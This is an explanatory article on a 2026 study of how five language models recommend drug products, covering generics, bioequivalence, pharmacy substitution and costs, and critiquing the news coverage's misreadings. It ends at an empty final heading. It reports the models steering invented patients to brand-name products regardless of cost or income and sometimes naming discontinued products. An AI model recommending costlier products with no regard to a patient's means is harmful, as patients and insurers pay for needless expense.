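# Brand-name drugs in AI chatbots' medication advice: the evidence on bias and cost

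## Brand-name drugs, generics and the choice a chatbot is asked to make

On 26 October 2026 *Nature Health* published online a study of how five language models, the AI systems that produce a chatbot's answers, recommend medicines. According to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), a joint announcement by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) and Osaka Metropolitan University, the models tended to favour brand-name drugs over generics and on average put one particular product first in 97.5 per cent of cases, even though several products with the same active ingredient were available for each disease. A Ukrainian news report of 2 November, 24 Канал's *Будьте обережні з порадами чат-ботів* (2026), described the result as a commercial bias.

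Whether a chatbot's preference for brand-name drugs matters to a patient's health or finances depends largely on the medicines themselves, starting with how brand-name drugs differ from generics.

### One ingredient, many products

A medicine's active ingredient is the substance that produces its effect. Atorvastatin, for instance, lowers cholesterol. It is one of the statins, a very widely prescribed family of drugs. A brand-name drug is sold under a trade name, usually by the company that first won approval for the active ingredient. The best-known brand of atorvastatin is Lipitor, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in December 1996.

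A generic drug usually costs less than the brand-name version. By law, it must contain the same active ingredient in the same strength, according to Harvard Health's 2011 article *Consumers could save as generic Lipitor hits the market*. The colour, the shape and the inactive ingredients that hold a tablet together may differ. Ranbaxy, an Indian company, won the first FDA approval for generic Lipitor, or atorvastatin, on 30 November 2011. Many other makers followed, including Accord and Agnitio, both listed on the Drugs.com page *Generic Lipitor Availability*, as well as Teva, Apotex and Aurobindo. Each maker's tablet is a separate drug product, so a request for "atorvastatin 20 mg" doesn't specify which one the patient will get.

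An authorised generic is the brand's own medicine without the brand's name on the box, generally sold under the brand's original approval. Pharmacy Times' *Greenstone* (2015) noted that such products therefore have the same inactive ingredients as well as the same active one. Pfizer's Lipitor had an authorised generic from the first day of generic competition. Packaging World's *'Largest generic drug launch in history' begins* reported that Pfizer made the tablets, Watson Pharmaceuticals sold them, and an estimated 70 per cent of Watson's sales went back to Pfizer. A bottle marked Lipitor and one marked atorvastatin can thus hold the same tablet at very different prices. The FDA's list of authorised generics (2026) has hundreds of entries.

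The size of the gap between brand and generic prices depends on whose price is used. The cleanest comparison uses the pharmacy acquisition cost, what a pharmacy pays its supplier. The State of Tennessee's *Average Actual Acquisition Cost (AAAC) Price List* (2025) puts generic atorvastatin 80 mg at six cents a tablet in December 2025. For brand-name Lipitor 80 mg, NDCList's *Drug Pricing Lipitor* reproduces a price of $18.40 a tablet from the federal government's survey of pharmacy invoices, in effect from January 2025. The two surveys are eleven months apart, but no plausible price change in that time would close a gap of about 300 to 1. The arrival of generics did not bring down the price of Lipitor, which was $6.40 in the same federal series in July 2013 and has nearly tripled since.

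Patients see other prices on GoodRx, a company that publishes drug prices and issues discount coupons. Two of its guides, both titled *How Much Is Atorvastatin Without Insurance?* (Rhinehart, 2026) and dated 4 May 2026, give different prices for Lipitor, the brand-name version. One lists the lowest GoodRx price for a month of Lipitor 20 mg as $590.80. The other gives an "exclusive cash price" of $134.40, which looks like a special offer.

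| Price | Generic atorvastatin | Lipitor |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy acquisition cost, one 80 mg tablet | $0.06 | $18.40 |
| Average without insurance, 30 tablets of 20 mg | about $61 | not given |
| Lowest price through GoodRx, 30 tablets of 20 mg | $6.00 to $6.10 | $134.40 or $590.80 |
| With the manufacturer's savings card, one month | not applicable | $4 for eligible patients |

The last row is unusual because a patient with commercial insurance and a savings card may pay less for Lipitor than another patient pays for the generic, while the insurer bears most of the brand's cost. "Expensive" can therefore mean expensive for the patient, the insurer or the pharmacy, and a headline about costly recommendations should make clear which.

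### How a regulator decides that a generic is equivalent

The maker of a generic has to show that its product is bioequivalent to the brand, meaning that it delivers the active ingredient into the blood at the same rate and to the same extent. It does not repeat the large trials that showed the original drug to work. The usual study is a crossover, in which a few dozen healthy volunteers take a single dose of each product in random order, with a pause between doses long enough to clear the first from the body. Researchers draw blood repeatedly after each dose and plot the drug's concentration over time. They summarise each curve by its peak (Cmax) and the area under it (AUC), which measures total exposure to the drug.

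The statisticians then take the ratio of generic to brand for each measure, working on a logarithmic scale, and calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval around it. The generic passes if the whole interval falls between 80 and 125 per cent for both Cmax and AUC. These limits are symmetrical as ratios, since 1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25.

Separate quality standards govern how much drug a tablet contains, for brands and generics alike, so this rule does not allow a generic to contain anything from 20 per cent less to 25 per cent more, as people often think. The rule is also much stricter than it looks, because the entire confidence interval has to fall within the limits, not only the average. For example, in a study with 24 volunteers and a drug whose blood levels vary by 20 per cent from one dose to the next in the same person, the interval stretches about 10 per cent either side of the measured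 ratio. The ratio itself therefore has to lie between roughly 88 and 113 per cent for the product to pass. In practice, the difference is usually smaller still. When FDA staff pooled 2,070 such studies from 1996 to 2007, generic and brand differed in total exposure by 3.6 per cent on average.

The test measures blood levels in healthy people, and the regulator infers from equal blood levels that the drugs will have equal effects in patients. For most drugs that inference is safe, because a difference of a few per cent in blood levels has no effect a doctor could detect. It needs more care for a small group of drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, meaning that the dose that works is close to the dose that harms or the dose that fails. Examples are warfarin, which prevents blood clots, phenytoin, which treats epilepsy, and tacrolimus, which stops the body rejecting a transplanted organ. For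 such drugs the FDA tightens the limits, to about 90 to 111 per cent where levels vary little within one person. British regulators go further with oral tacrolimus and advise doctors to prescribe it by brand name, so that a patient stays on one product. Their concern is switching between any two products, including two generics, so it gives no reason to start with the most famous brand.

Once the FDA is satisfied, it gives a generic a code that marks it as interchangeable with the brand. For ordinary tablets the code is AB, and Aurobindo's *Atorvastatin Calcium Tablets 20mg* has it, with Lipitor named as the reference. Atorvaliq, a liquid form of atorvastatin useful to people who cannot swallow tablets, does not have this code, so a pharmacist cannot treat it as a substitute for Lipitor.

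### Ingredient, product and name

A person who asks a chatbot what to take for high cholesterol is asking several questions at once, and news reports about the *Nature Health* study have tended to treat them as one.

One question is which ingredient, if any, is medically right for the patient. Atorvastatin and rosuvastatin, for example, are different substances with different doses and interactions, and for some people neither is right. A wrong answer can injure the patient.

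Another choice is which product containing that ingredient the patient should receive. Lipitor and an AB-coded tablet differ almost entirely in price and supply, though there are exceptions, already described, for liquids and for drugs such as tacrolimus. The study examined this choice. Pace (2026) reported in *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi* that the researchers asked each model to name three FDA-approved products, and that more than five were available for each ingredient on average.

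People say "Lipitor" when they mean atorvastatin and "Tylenol" when they mean acetaminophen, and a doctor who writes the brand name on a prescription may have no preference about which tablet the pharmacist hands over. Similarly, a chatbot that writes "Lipitor" could be recommending one company's product or just using a familiar name for the ingredient.

Confusing these questions makes the result sound more alarming. 24 Канал told its readers that chatbots favour heavily promoted medicines instead of weighing their real clinical effectiveness, and Pace wrote that the drugs they recommend are not always the most suitable. Both claims suggest a failure of medical judgement, but two products with the same ingredient, form and AB code have no known difference in effectiveness. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, was more exact, telling readers at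 the outset that the passed-over alternatives had the same active ingredient. A model that always names Lipitor may be wasting somebody's money, but on that evidence it is not recommending the wrong drug.

### Who picks the box

Even the waste is uncertain, because in the United States the name on a prescription seldom determines which product the patient gets. Every state has a law that either requires or allows pharmacists to substitute an equivalent generic when the prescriber wrote the brand name, though a few states require the patient's consent. A doctor who wants the brand has to block the substitution, typically by adding "dispense as written" or whatever wording the state requires. Patients can also insist on the brand, though many insurers then charge them the difference in price. Otherwise, pharmacists ordinarily fill a prescription for Lipitor with generic atorvastatin.

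Several other countries address the problem earlier, when the doctor writes the prescription. Since 2015, France has required prescribers to use the ingredient's international nonproprietary name, which the World Health Organization assigns, and lets them add a brand. Australia has required most subsidised prescriptions to list the ingredient first since 2021. Doctors in England habitually prescribe by ingredient, a practice that medical schools teach, the health service encourages and prescribing software supports. The National Health Service's dictionary of medicines has one general entry for "Atorvastatin 20mg tablets" and separate entries for the products that fit it. OpenPrescribing, a site that publishes the service's prescribing data, lists one of these products, Lipitor, at £24.64 for 28 tablets (*AMPP 1339011000001102*) and another, a generic from Milpharm, at 80 pence.

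A brand name in a chatbot's answer can do more damage in England than in the United States. A community pharmacist in England who receives a prescription for Lipitor must normally supply Lipitor, because the rules give no general right to substitute. An English doctor who copied the brand name into a prescription would therefore commit the health service to the more expensive product, whereas an American pharmacist would usually substitute the generic. Medicines sold without a prescription lack that safeguard in both countries. Nobody has the job of offering a cheaper equivalent to a shopper who reads "Tylenol" on a screen and then takes it off the shelf.

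### How much is at stake, and for how many people

Generics made up 89 per cent of US prescriptions in 2025 but 11.6 per cent of spending on prescription drugs, according to the *2026 Savings Report* (2026) from AAM, the trade association of generic manufacturers. Roughly 4 billion generic prescriptions cost $106 billion, or about $26 each, while about 485 million brand prescriptions cost $804 billion, or about $1,660 each. The generic shares were similar in 2024, at about 90 and 12 per cent, according to AAM's *The U.S. Generic & Biosimilar Medicines Savings Report* (2025). Both reports include biosimilars, which are near-copies of medicines made from living cells, in their figures for generics.

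The association has an interest in making the contrast look stark, and generics' share of spending depends on how spending is measured. The association's two figures total $910 billion. *U.S. Medicine Use Climbs Amid Continued Affordability and Access Challenges* (2026), by IQVIA, the data company that worked on the association's report with it, gives $606 billion for the same year at net manufacturer prices, after manufacturers' rebates and discounts. Those rebates apply mainly to brand-name drugs. If spending on generics stayed at $106 billion, their share of the smaller total would be about 17 per cent.

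On either measure, most of the money goes to brands, but not all of that spending is avoidable. IQVIA attributes the growth in spending in 2025 to brands still protected from competitors, particularly those for cancer and immune diseases. Patients who need one of these drugs have no generic to choose. A chatbot that favors brand names can waste money only where an equivalent exists, as with Lipitor.

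Surveys give a fair idea of how many people consult chatbots about health, but a much rougher idea of how many ask about medicines. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Thirty-four per cent used chatbots for at least one health purpose, and 22 per cent used them for information about treatments. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found similar levels in a poll a few months earlier, in which 19 per cent of adults had used AI in the past year to understand or compare treatments for a physical condition. In a second KFF (2026) poll, published in June, 29 per cent used AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17 per cent two years before. By OpenAI's own count, reported in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*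 (2026), more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health questions each day.

The most relevant survey question comes from a poll of 2,057 adults for the Merck Manuals, a medical reference work owned by a drug company. *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026) reports that 26 per cent had asked an AI tool about a medicine's side effects or dosage. The poll counted voice assistants such as Siri as AI tools, which helps to explain why its overall figure for medical use, 62 per cent, is nearly double Pew's. Someone who asks about side effects usually already has the medicine, or at least knows its name, and none of these surveys measured how often people let a chatbot choose between a brand and a generic. KFF found that 58 per cent of adults who had used AI for advice about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

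## The simulated-patient study of five models

*Large language models show product name convergence in drug recommendations*, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, tested which drug products five language models chose for invented patients, something that surveys of chatbot users can't measure. The title is more exact than the news coverage, because the researchers studied product names and how far the models converged on them. The senior author was Daiju Ueda, a professor of artificial intelligence at Osaka Metropolitan University's medical school, and the first author was J. Sato, a postdoctoral researcher at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. JST, which helped fund the work, said it was done because hospitals are starting to use language models, many people hope the models will help choose medicines, and nobody had properly checked whether their choices lean one way.

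### How the researchers set up the choice

Wanjek reported that each case named a disease and an active ingredient and described a patient, whose demographic and socioeconomic details varied from case to case. For example, a case might describe a 58-year-old woman on a low income who has high cholesterol and needs atorvastatin. The model then had to name three FDA-approved products, and the first one listed was its first-choice recommendation.

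The most important design decision was to fix the ingredient in advance. If the researchers had asked what to take for high cholesterol, a model might have answered "Lipitor" because there were sound medical grounds for choosing atorvastatin over rosuvastatin, and they could not have distinguished this from brand bias. Once the ingredient is fixed, the brand-name and generic versions differ in little except price, supply and familiarity.

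The researchers wrote more than 177,000 cases covering 123 disease-drug pairs, or about 1,440 cases per pair if they spread them evenly. Each of the five models probably answered every case once, since that would produce about 885,000 answers, close to the totals reported by JST (about 880,000) and 24 Канал (about 883,000).

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 and Google DeepMind's MedGemma. Unlike the others, Google built MedGemma for developers of medical software and not for the public. Including it gives a rough check on whether medical training removes the bias towards brand names. The training apparently has little or no effect, since Wanjek reported that the five models largely agreed on which products to favour.

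The 880,000 answers establish how these five models behave on these 123 pairs. They are much weaker evidence of how the models would behave on other medicines, because 1,440 near-identical questions about atorvastatin reveal little more about insulin than one question does. Suppose a model's usual first choice was a brand for 75 per cent of the pairs. If the 123 pairs were a random sample of all such pairs, the margin of error on that figure would be nearly 8 percentage points either way. Treating all the answers as independent would give a margin of about a tenth of a point, which is far too small.

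### One product, nearly every time

The main result is the product concentration of 97.5 per cent, the average share of first choices that went to the single most often chosen product. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Take one model and one pair, high cholesterol and atorvastatin, with 1,440 invented patients, and count how often each product comes first. Suppose Lipitor comes first 1,404 times, one company's generic 30 times and another's 6 times. The concentration is the largest count divided by the total:

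1,404 ÷ 1,440 = 0.975, or 97.5 per cent.

Repeating this for each pair of disease and ingredient and averaging the results gives the kind of figure JST reported.

Whether 97.5 per cent is high depends on how many products the models could have named. Wanjek gave an average of 5.5 FDA-approved products for each ingredient. If a model named 5.5 products equally often, each would be named for about 18 per cent of patients, or 262 of the 1,440. If it picked at random, the most frequently named product would have a slightly higher share, about 19 per cent, because one product would get a little ahead by chance. The observed 97.5 per cent is more than five times either figure.

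The 18 per cent benchmark is a minimum, because it is based on the mean number of products per ingredient and would be higher if that number varied between ingredients. For example, if half the ingredients had two products each and the other half had nine, the mean would still be 5.5, but an even spread would give 50 per cent in the first half and 11 per cent in the second, or about 31 per cent overall. The observed concentration is far above that too, so the conclusion still holds.

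The 5.5 figure is a little puzzling, because atorvastatin and many other old, common tablets each have more makers than that. Either the sample included many ingredients with few competing products, or the researchers did not count each maker's version separately, perhaps grouping products by name instead. Grouping by name would count a dozen companies' tablets, all called "atorvastatin calcium", as one product, and the models would then have had fewer alternatives to choose from than a pharmacist has.

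An average can also hide a lot of variation. If the models chose the same product every time for 95 per cent of the pairs (about 117), and split their choices equally between two products for the other 5 per cent (about six), the average would again be 97.5.

The average concentration of 97.5 per cent does indicate that the models' first suggestions hardly depended on the patient. The researchers varied the patients' social circumstances, and a model that gave weight to ability to pay should have changed its recommendation for the poorer ones. If a fifth of the cases for a given pair described someone short of money, and the model switched to a cheap generic for all of them, the concentration for that pair could not have exceeded 80 per cent. Given the average, this can have happened for only a small minority of pairs. It is somewhat reassuring that the models did not reserve one product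 for the rich and another for the poor on any large scale. But a patient who could not afford the brand would usually have got the same first suggestion as one who could.

Concentration is a problem when the recommended product is needlessly expensive or unavailable, but it is not a fault in itself. A hospital that stocks only one company's atorvastatin because that company offered the best price has a concentration of 100 per cent, and this benefits both its patients and its finances. Similarly, a chatbot should give the same answer to two patients who differ only in ways that have no bearing on the product, rather than vary the manufacturer for the sake of fairness.

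The score also depends on how much randomness the user or developer allows in the model's answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and software then picks one. If a model gave Lipitor a 40 per cent chance and its two nearest rivals 30 per cent each, it would name Lipitor every time if the software always took the most likely option. A concentration near 100 per cent can therefore come from either a strong or a weak preference. The difference doesn't affect the person reading the answer, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how hard the tendency would be to change.

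Pace wrote that the systems named the same drug as their first choice in 97.5 per cent of cases. This figure could measure either agreement between the five models or consistency within each model, and five perfectly consistent models could still favour five different companies. It measures agreement only if the researchers pooled the models' answers before counting. In that case, a single dissenting model would have lowered the score for a pair to 80 per cent, which could have happened in at most one pair in eight given an average of 97.5. If the researchers scored each model separately, the figure does not measure agreement, and the evidence for agreement is Wanjek's statement that the models largely favoured the same products.

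A matching answer from a second chatbot adds very little when the models share a tendency, though a careful person might take it as confirmation.

### Why 97.5 per cent is not the share of brands

The 97.5 per cent figure measures how often the favourite product came first, whether that was a brand or a generic. 24 Канал misread it, telling readers that in 97.5 per cent of cases the algorithms put a single commercial brand first and discarded identical, much cheaper alternatives. Four hypothetical models illustrate the difference. Each chooses among products for ten ingredients, and every ingredient has one brand and four generics.

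| How the imaginary model chooses | Product concentration | Brands among first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Always the brand | 100% | 100% |
| Always the same cheap generic for each ingredient | 100% | 0% |
| Always the brand for five ingredients, always one particular generic for the other five | 100% | 50% |
| At random among the five products | about 20% | about 20% |

Concentration can also understate how often a model names a brand. Lipitor and Atorvaliq, the liquid version, are both brand names for atorvastatin. A model that split its first choices equally between them would name a brand every time but have a concentration of only 50 per cent.

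The evidence that the models leaned towards brands is separate and less precise. JST described a tendency to prefer original products to generics, and Wanjek quoted Ueda as saying the recommendations were "mostly for brand-name drugs", which could mean any share above half. 24 Канал's own report gives some reason to doubt that the share was as high as 97.5 per cent. According to the report, the models chose the most expensive option in 74.5 per cent of cases, and for most ingredients the brand is the most expensive option.

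So a reader of 24 Канал would have concluded that a chatbot offers a generic first about one time in forty. The real figure may be several times higher. The tendency to favour brands is still well supported, because both the announcement and the senior author describe it, but its size should not be inferred from a statistic about something else.

### Google results, Wikipedia pages and products no longer sold

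Ueda said the favoured products were also highly visible in Google searches and had dedicated Wikipedia pages. Pace correctly called this a correlation, because the researchers compared the models' choices with how prominent each product already was. They did not change a product's visibility to see whether the models' choices changed.

Brand status, search ranking and having a Wikipedia page tend to go together, so these are not three independent findings. A brand has usually been on sale longer than its generics and has one distinctive name that everybody uses, while attention to the generics is split among many makers. Even if models favoured brands for a reason unrelated to the internet, their choices would still correlate with Google's results. A fairer test would check whether models still favour the more visible of two products of the same kind, such as two brands of one ingredient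 or two companies' generics.

How to interpret the Wikipedia measure depends on whether a redirect counts as a dedicated page. English-language Wikipedia normally titles its articles on medicines by ingredient and redirects brand names to them, so a reader who looks up Lipitor lands on the page for atorvastatin. If redirects count, the measure comes close to measuring whether a product has a famous name. If they don't, many of the best-known brands have no page, and those that do are an unusual group.

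Pace also reported that the models tended to neglect recently approved medicines. Because the ingredient was fixed, a newer product was generally another version of the same drug, so this neglect doesn't usually mean that patients miss out on better treatments. Generics are approved after the brand, often by a decade or more. A model that prefers the original will therefore pass over later products, and the neglect of newer medicines may largely reflect the same preference for brands. The exceptions are new forms of an old ingredient, such as Atorvaliq, where a patient could lose out if the model overlooks them.

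Some of the products that the models recommended were no longer on the market, according to Pace. This is the clearest error in the results, because no view about brands, prices or prescribing habits can justify it. The harm is probably small in an American pharmacy, where the pharmacist will notice and supply an equivalent. The error matters more as a sign of how the models work without a current list of products, since a medicine can leave the market while decades of text about it stay online. A product can also keep its FDA approval after its maker stops selling it, so a model asked for approved products might correctly name one that patients can no longer buy. In Wanjek's report, Ueda called for checks on how medical AI handles "cost and regulatory information" as well as on its choice of products.

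### How far the choices matched real prescriptions

24 Канал reported that the models' recommendations matched doctors' actual prescriptions in only 29.7 per cent of answers. The figure needs some caution because the same outlet misread the concentration result. The mismatch itself is better supported, as Wanjek also reported that the models' choices often differed from real prescribing, and Pace reported that the models tended to overlook the products doctors prescribe most.

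How poor a match rate of 29.7 per cent is depends on how the researchers defined a match. They may have compared each first choice with the product doctors prescribed most often for that ingredient. In that case, choosing at random among 5.5 products would give a match about 18 per cent of the time, so the models did somewhat better than chance but still missed the doctors' most common choice in seven cases out of ten.

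The researchers may instead have compared the models' choices with the whole mix of prescriptions, in which case the highest possible score would be much lower. Suppose doctors divide their prescriptions for an ingredient among four products in shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. A model that always names the same product can match at most 40 per cent of them, by choosing the market leader. Part of a low score would then result from always naming one product. Even a model that behaved like a sensible doctor with one habitual choice would seem out of step with the profession as a whole.

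American prescription records are also hard to compare with the models' answers, because pharmacists so often substitute a generic for the brand a doctor prescribed. If the records show what pharmacists dispensed, a doctor who wrote "Lipitor" out of habit is recorded as prescribing generic atorvastatin, while a model that wrote "Lipitor" is still counted as choosing the brand. The comparison would then make doctors appear to prescribe brand names less often than they do, and part of the gap between doctors and models would come from the pharmacists' substitutions.

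The mismatch with real prescriptions is a problem because the models lean towards originals in a country where nine in ten prescriptions are for generics. Doctors have their own brand loyalties, so their prescriptions are not a standard of correctness, and recommending a cheaper equivalent instead would be an improvement.

### From the finding to the headline

JST gave its announcement a sober title, stating that AI models' drug recommendations concentrate on particular products. Within days, coverage began to stray from that claim. An Italian agency report of 28 October stayed close to it, and Zazoom ran the report as *I modelli IA tendono a consigliare i farmaci più visibili sul web* (2026), a headline about the drugs most visible on the web. On the same day, pressetext's *KI-Sprachmodelle versagen bei Medikamenten* claimed that language models fail when it comes to medicines. By mid-November,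 Zazoom's *Le IA consigliano solo i farmaci più costosi* (2026) claimed that AIs recommend only the most expensive drugs. Redacción Médica's *¿Qué tal se le da a la IA recomendar fármacos?* (2026), written for Spanish health professionals, did better than most, with a headline about too much trust in digital fame.

24 Канал made the strongest claims. Its Ukrainian version summarized the main points in one sentence, saying that AI prefers heavily promoted, expensive medicines to affordable alternatives with a similar action, and that the study revealed a substantial commercial skew. That sentence contains several claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

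| Wording in the coverage | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|
| Alternatives with a similar action | Products with the same active ingredient |
| Heavily promoted medicines | Products prominent in Google searches or with Wikipedia pages |
| One commercial brand in 97.5% of cases | One product, of whatever kind, in 97.5% of first choices |
| Only the most expensive drugs | A lean towards brands, and a separate estimate of cost |
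| A commercial skew | A pattern in the answers, with no test of a commercial cause |

The coverage understated how similar the study's alternatives were to the brand-name drugs. Two drugs with a similar action may be different substances, and a model could have a medical reason to prefer one of them. The researchers ruled out that explanation by keeping the active ingredient the same. This also greatly weakens pressetext's headline, since a choice between equivalent tablets is unlikely to be a medical failure.

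The coverage claimed more than the researchers measured when it used the word "promoted". Promotion is what a company does to sell a product, such as advertising, visiting doctors or giving out free samples. Visibility is how easily people come across the product, whatever the reason. Advertising can make a drug famous, but so can thirty years of use, a lawsuit, a recall or a shortage that makes the news. Promotion may also leave little trace online, as when a sales representative takes a box of samples to a surgery. A study of promotion would need each product's marketing budget, or an experiment that adds advertisements and checks for a change, like the one Shryock (2026) reported in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*. Wanjek's article describes the design more accurately than the other English and Italian accounts, but it too blamed "company promotion" and put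 marketing in its headline.

Calling the bias "commercial" is fair if it means that the pattern benefits companies with well-known brands. Most readers will take it to mean that commercial interests produced the pattern, through payment, advertising or the design of the product, and nothing in the study supports that. 24 Канал encouraged this reading with a picture caption stating that AI deliberately chooses the most expensive drugs online. The researchers did not test for any such intention. They also did not measure or rule out an earlier commercial influence, since decades of marketing may well have shaped the text from which the models learned.

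The word "expensive" has better, though indirect, support. The researchers estimated that following the models would add $55.6 million a year to what pharmacies pay for the analysed prescriptions. But a model can choose expensive products without using their prices, if it favours famous brands and those usually cost more. "Only the most expensive" is wrong even by 24 Канал's numbers, which leave about a quarter of the choices as something else.

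### A question that invites brand names

The models had to name products, which may have tilted the result toward brands even without any preference for them. Teva's generic version of Lipitor has no brand name, so the FDA lists it, and pharmacists label it, as atorvastatin calcium. To name it as a product, a model has to write something like "atorvastatin calcium tablets, Teva", and people rarely talk about medicines that way. Many doctors asked for three products containing atorvastatin would also begin with Lipitor, and some would struggle to think of a third.

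The case and the instruction both gave the model the ingredient, so answering "atorvastatin" would have looked like a failure to answer. Outside the experiment, naming only the ingredient is often the best reply. A person who asks a chatbot about high cholesterol and reads "your doctor may suggest a statin such as atorvastatin" has received no product recommendation and will probably leave the pharmacy with a generic.

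This objection does not refute the result, because a model could have put a named company's generic first, and by Ueda's account the models mostly recommended brands. The answers also shifted somewhat when the researchers told the models to prefer cheaper or generic products, which would have been impossible if the format allowed only brand names. The objection does limit how widely the figure applies. The study measures what models do when someone demands a product, and people who already know the ingredient and want to know which company's version to buy are probably a small share of those who ask chatbots about medicines.

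Counting only first choices also ignores the other two products in each answer. If Lipitor came first and a generic second, the reader still saw the cheaper option. A list of three brands, for an ingredient with that many, would be a worse answer, but the concentration score treats the two lists alike. Order does matter, particularly for a hurried reader or for software that takes the first entry automatically. It matters much less for a patient who reads all three lines and asks the pharmacist about the difference.

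### Invented cases and real conversations

Inventing patients is a good way to detect a model's tendencies. Researchers can change one detail at a time, give every model the same case and collect hundreds of thousands of answers without exposing anyone to bad advice. No study of real patients could hold the ingredient constant across 1,440 people who differ only in the chosen details.

Simulated patients are a poor way to find out how brand-name recommendations affect people. A real patient might ask whether there is a cheaper version, or mention that they already take the generic, that their insurer won't cover the brand or that the last tablet upset their stomach. The simulated cases ended after the chatbot's first reply, so they couldn't show how such details would change the advice, or what would happen when a patient took it to a doctor or pharmacist.

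A chatbot also differs from the model it is built on. Several reports referred to ChatGPT, while JST listed the model, GPT-5.4. A company that runs a chatbot adds its own instructions, may let the model search the web and may keep a record of earlier conversations. Any of these could change which product comes first. Web search could make the brand less likely to come first if it found a current price list, or more likely if it found the brand's own website. Companies also replace their models every few months, so the 97.5 per cent figure applies to the five versions tested, answering one form of question.

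## Estimates of what the recommendations would cost

The researchers estimated what pharmacies would pay if they supplied the products the models recommended. According to Wanjek, annual acquisition costs for the analysed prescriptions would rise by $55.6 million, "roughly eleven times the original total". JST said drug costs could rise markedly but gave no dollar figure.

### How the simulation works

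The researchers added up what pharmacies pay for the mix of products that patients now get on a set of real prescriptions. They then replaced that mix with the models' recommendations and added up the cost again. The $55.6 million is the difference between the two totals.

Atorvastatin shows how the arithmetic works. At the acquisition costs given earlier, 30 tablets of 80 mg cost a pharmacy $1.80 as a generic and $552 as Lipitor. Imagine 1,000 such prescriptions, of which pharmacies fill 970 with a generic and 30 with Lipitor:

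970 × $1.80 + 30 × $552 = $18,306.

Now let a model name Lipitor for 97.5 per cent of the patients and a generic for the rest:

975 × $552 + 25 × $1.80 = $538,245.

The bill is 29 times as large as before. But the 30 patients who already got Lipitor account for nine-tenths of the original bill, so the multiple depends heavily on the number of such patients.

| Imagined share of real prescriptions filled with Lipitor | Real cost | Cost with the model's choices | Multiple |
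|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7,302 | $538,245 | 74 |
| 3% | $18,306 | $538,245 | 29 |
| 10% | $56,820 | $538,245 | 9 |

An elevenfold result is therefore unsurprising for a group of older drugs with cheap generics. It reflects the low price of American generics as much as the models' tendency to recommend brands. One widely prescribed ingredient with an expensive brand could also account for most of the $55.6 million, while dozens of others add almost nothing.

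### Eleven times the total, or 1 per cent?

Pharmacies were originally paying between $5 million and $5.6 million for these prescriptions, depending on what Wanjek's phrase means. If the rise was eleven times the original total, that total was about $5.05 million ($55.6 million ÷ 11). If the new total was eleven times the original, the rise was ten times the original, which was then $5.56 million.

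Even the $55.6 million rise is less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of American drug spending, which IQVIA put at $606 billion for 2025 after rebates. The number of prescriptions must also have been fairly small. At $26 each, the average for an American generic prescription, $5.56 million would pay for about 214,000. At $1.80 each, the acquisition cost of a month's atorvastatin, it would pay for about 3 million. Americans fill roughly 4.5 billion prescriptions a year.

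Pace gave Italian readers a very different impression, writing that the models' recommendations could increase US drug spending by $55.6 million, or "over 1 per cent". These figures are inconsistent, because 1 per cent of US drug spending would be at least $6 billion. The percentage may refer only to the analysed prescriptions, but then pharmacies were already paying about $5.5 billion for them, and switching most patients to brands would have added only about 1 per cent. That is very hard to believe when a brand can cost 300 times as much as its generic, and JST is unlikely to have described such a small rise as marked.

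Wanjek's version is much more plausible. The Italian figure of "over 1 per cent" may come from a misread comma. An elevenfold rise is written as "1,100 per cent" in English, but Italians use the comma as a decimal point and would read the number as 1.1. This is a guess, but if it is right, it also favours the lower baseline of $5.05 million, because the rise itself would be eleven times the original cost.

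The result can't be scaled up to the whole country, because the study's 123 pairs of disease and drug don't represent the national market, and the multiple may differ greatly from one group of drugs to another. Eleven times the $106 billion that Americans spend on generics is about $1.2 trillion, more than the US spends on all prescription drugs by any of the estimates given earlier.

### How often the models chose the most expensive product

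Only 24 Канал claims that the models chose the most expensive available option in 74.5 per cent of cases. Wanjek, Pace and JST do not give this figure. Because 24 Канал also misread the concentration figure, the 74.5 per cent is best treated as unconfirmed.

The meaning of the 74.5 per cent figure is also unclear. The literal reading is more likely, that the model picked the highest-priced product on the market about three times in four. Picking at random among 5.5 products would do so about 18 per cent of the time. 24 Канал introduced the figure with the words "compared with standard prescriptions from real doctors", which could mean that the model's choice cost more than the doctor's in 74.5 per cent of cases. But the outlet also reported that models and doctors agreed in 29.7 per cent of answers, and neither choice costs more when both are the same product. The two shares add up to 104.2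 per cent, which is impossible under this reading if they describe the same set of answers.

On that reading, the figure is compatible with the dollar estimate. If brands cost 20 times as much as generics and pharmacies supplied them for 2 per cent of real prescriptions, raising that share to 74.5 per cent would multiply the bill by eleven. But many other combinations of price ratio and starting share would give the same result, so this doesn't confirm either number.

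The 74.5 per cent figure also doesn't measure how much money is involved. Picking a seven-cent tablet over a six-cent one counts as choosing the most expensive option, just as picking Lipitor at $18.40 does.

### What acquisition-cost data measure

The $18.40 price for Lipitor comes from the National Average Drug Acquisition Cost (NADAC), the best-known American source for what pharmacies pay for drugs. It is published by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of the main public health insurance programmes. Each month a contractor asks a sample of retail pharmacies for their invoices and works out an average price per tablet, millilitre or gram. Many states use these averages to decide what Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, should pay pharmacies for drugs. Neither Wanjek nor JST named the price series behind the $55.6 million, so it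 is unclear whether that figure is based on NADAC.

Acquisition cost is a sensible basis for comparing products because it does not depend on the patient's insurance and leaves out the retail mark-ups that make one pharmacy's price several times another's.

CMS calculates one NADAC price for all generics with the same ingredient, strength and form, so a model that always named Teva's atorvastatin instead of Accord's would appear to add no cost, whatever the two companies charge. NADAC also relies on invoice prices, which omit discounts that pharmacies receive later. Wholesalers often give these discounts on generics, so the true price gap between brand and generic can be wider than the published one.

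### From the simulation to a real bill

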